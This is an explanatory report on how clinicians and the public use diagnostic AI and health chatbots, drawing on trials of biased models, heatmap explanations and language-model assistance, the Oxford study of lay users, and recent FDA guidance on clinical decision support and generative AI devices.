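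The study involved 572 clinicians in 13 states, and 457 of them completed at least one case. Each case described a hospital patient with acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Two cases without AI established a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six more came with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. One of the biases was to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

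| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a heatmap shows only which parts of the image influenced the model's prediction. The clinician has to work out that the highlighted area has no bearing on pneumonia, conclude that the prediction is worthless, and then diagnose the patient unaided.

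The uncertainty is wide enough that heatmaps could recover about seven points, so they might be more useful than they appear. At the measured rates, AI with heatmaps would help clinicians overall as long as fewer than about a third of its predictions were biased in this way. Without heatmaps, the limit would be about a fifth. A heatmap is also harder to check than a reference to a treatment guideline. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that showing a basis for a prediction is not enough, but weaker evidence against the documents and references the FDA has in mind.

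The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study that separates the recommendation from the explanation more directly. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and then to 88.5% with the heatmap. The second gain was not statistically significant, and because the heatmap always came last, some of it could have come from looking at the scan a third time.

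### Clinicians working with language models

A language model usually gives its recommendation and its reasons in the same text, so most trials measure their combined effect. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed patients with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model and none of those without it got the diagnosis right.

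This is a very large gain, but it is weak evidence about explanation, since students could have achieved it by copying the model's first diagnosis. Practising doctors have less to gain and may reject good advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

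*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a trial that came closer to the situation in the law, because the model cited source passages for its answers. In the trial, 46 physicians who assess skin conditions completed 16 questions each, giving 736 paired decisions. On some questions the model's answer or its citations were wrong, and the invitations did not mention this. The study concluded that the model made the physicians more accurate but also led them to rely on false output.

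These two findings are compatible. The model was right on 86.4% of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample. Relying too much on such an accurate model can still raise physicians' average accuracy, even if the sources don't help them notice its errors. To measure the sources' effect, a trial would have to give every physician the same answers and vary only the supporting material, as the LSAT experiment with ChatGPT-5 did.

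### What happened when the public asked

The exemption covers only software for health professionals, not software for the public. In a study of public use, Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having the symptoms in one or two short scenarios, such as a persistent headache. Participants chose the health service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each consulted one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

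Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of those conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
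| Model named one while talking with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot chose services about equally well but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the other group did.

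Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out details the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people sent very similar messages describing the signs of bleeding around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was told to seek emergency care.

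More information was lost in passing from the models back to the users. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but only about half that share of users included one in their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Users therefore chose hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. The scoring did not penalise extra wrong answers, so a participant who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have been correct about twice as often.

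Bean and colleagues can only suggest why people chose badly. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could offer. Two appeared to judge the model as they would a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another user had a better method and seems to have held back some symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them later. Most people cannot do this because they don't know which symptoms distinguish one condition from another.

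*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a similar weakness when ten laypeople and five physicians rated several models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, these findings are only suggestive. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, which concerned radiology reports, found, however, that laypeople who had been wrong at first sometimes reached the right answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction.

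The Oxford study is limited because its participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or panic. It also tested models from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, though Bean and colleagues doubt that this alone would help. Neither performance on licensing-exam questions nor results with simulated patients predicted how well people did with the same model. When GPT-4o played the user, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Its scores were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard, so a developer who tested only with simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

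### Listing possibilities or giving a direction

A list of possibilities suits a doctor, who can examine the patient and rule some of them out. The FDA's third criterion favours lists because they leave the judgement to the professional. The people in the Oxford study struggled with that judgement. A list of migraine, tension headache and bleeding around the brain may be medically sound, but the first two usually call for rest and the third for an ambulance. "Go to hospital now" is more useful to someone who cannot tell them apart, and it does not require a diagnosis.

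A clear direction has to be right, though, and the models were much less reliable at this. Given the full scenario, they chose the right service 56.3% of the time on average, compared with 43.0% for the participants. If everyone had followed a model that knew all the facts, about 13 more people in every 100 would have chosen correctly, and 44 would still have been wrong. A direction also leaves out the alternatives, so if a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to stay at home, the patient may never hear of the condition that should have worried them.

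Estimates of how often newer chatbots make this mistake depend on the test. One study reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that forcing a model to answer with one of four letters caused some of those failures. More natural questions raised accuracy by 6.4 points. The paper does not conclude that natural conversation solves the problem. It also points out that whoever writes a test case has already decided much of which symptoms matter, and the Oxford participants struggled with that decision.

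Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper argues that tests should start with the vague, misspelled messages patients actually send, and check whether the model asks the key questions before it answers. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) also argues for seeking context, although clarifying questions can make users less careful with the answer that follows.

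A newer trial had a better outcome with a more modest task, preparing people for a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent that leads people through the steps of preparing. Researchers offered the trial to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health than the chatbot's, and about as safe. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared, know what they wanted to ask and want to use the tool again.

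This design avoids much of the conflict between listing possibilities and telling patients what to do, because the patient takes the list to a doctor who can choose among them. However, the benefits to patients were measured only by ratings they gave immediately after the conversation, before they could know whether the appointment went better. The agents were also compared with another chatbot, so the results cannot show that they do better than an ordinary web search, which the chatbots in the Oxford study failed to do.

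### Rules for consumer health chatbots

Software that makes recommendations to patients cannot qualify for the exemption, however well it explains them. The FDA states that software supporting or providing recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose. The FDA once planned not to regulate some lower-risk patient software, but Arnold & Porter (2022), another law firm, noted that the 2022 guidance dropped this policy.

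In practice, the position is less strict than it sounds, because other FDA policies leave some low-risk software unregulated and the Cures Act separately exempts programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. The FDA revised its policy on such wellness products on the same day in January 2026, which Foley's *Digital Health Policy* describes as a relaxation. A program that suggests better sleeping habits can therefore fall outside the device rules, while one that tells a patient a headache may be a haemorrhage appears to fall within them. A general chatbot can do both in one conversation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not address consumer chatbots and symptom checkers.

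On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. It proposes judging risk by how far the software directs the user or acts on its own, and by how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper leaves open which generative AI programs count as devices. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Meanwhile, surveys cited by Bean and colleagues suggest that one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month.

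The proposed scale is based on the consequences of incorrect outputs, so a list of possible conditions would generally count as less risky than an instruction to stay at home. That ranking makes sense if the danger comes from wrong outputs, but it misses a failure seen in the Oxford study, where many people received a relevant suggestion and did not use it. Tests with real users, which Bean and colleagues recommend before any public release, would detect that failure.

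*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. There is already disagreement about who should be responsible for errors. The Cures Act exempts software on the assumption that a professional will make the final check. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.
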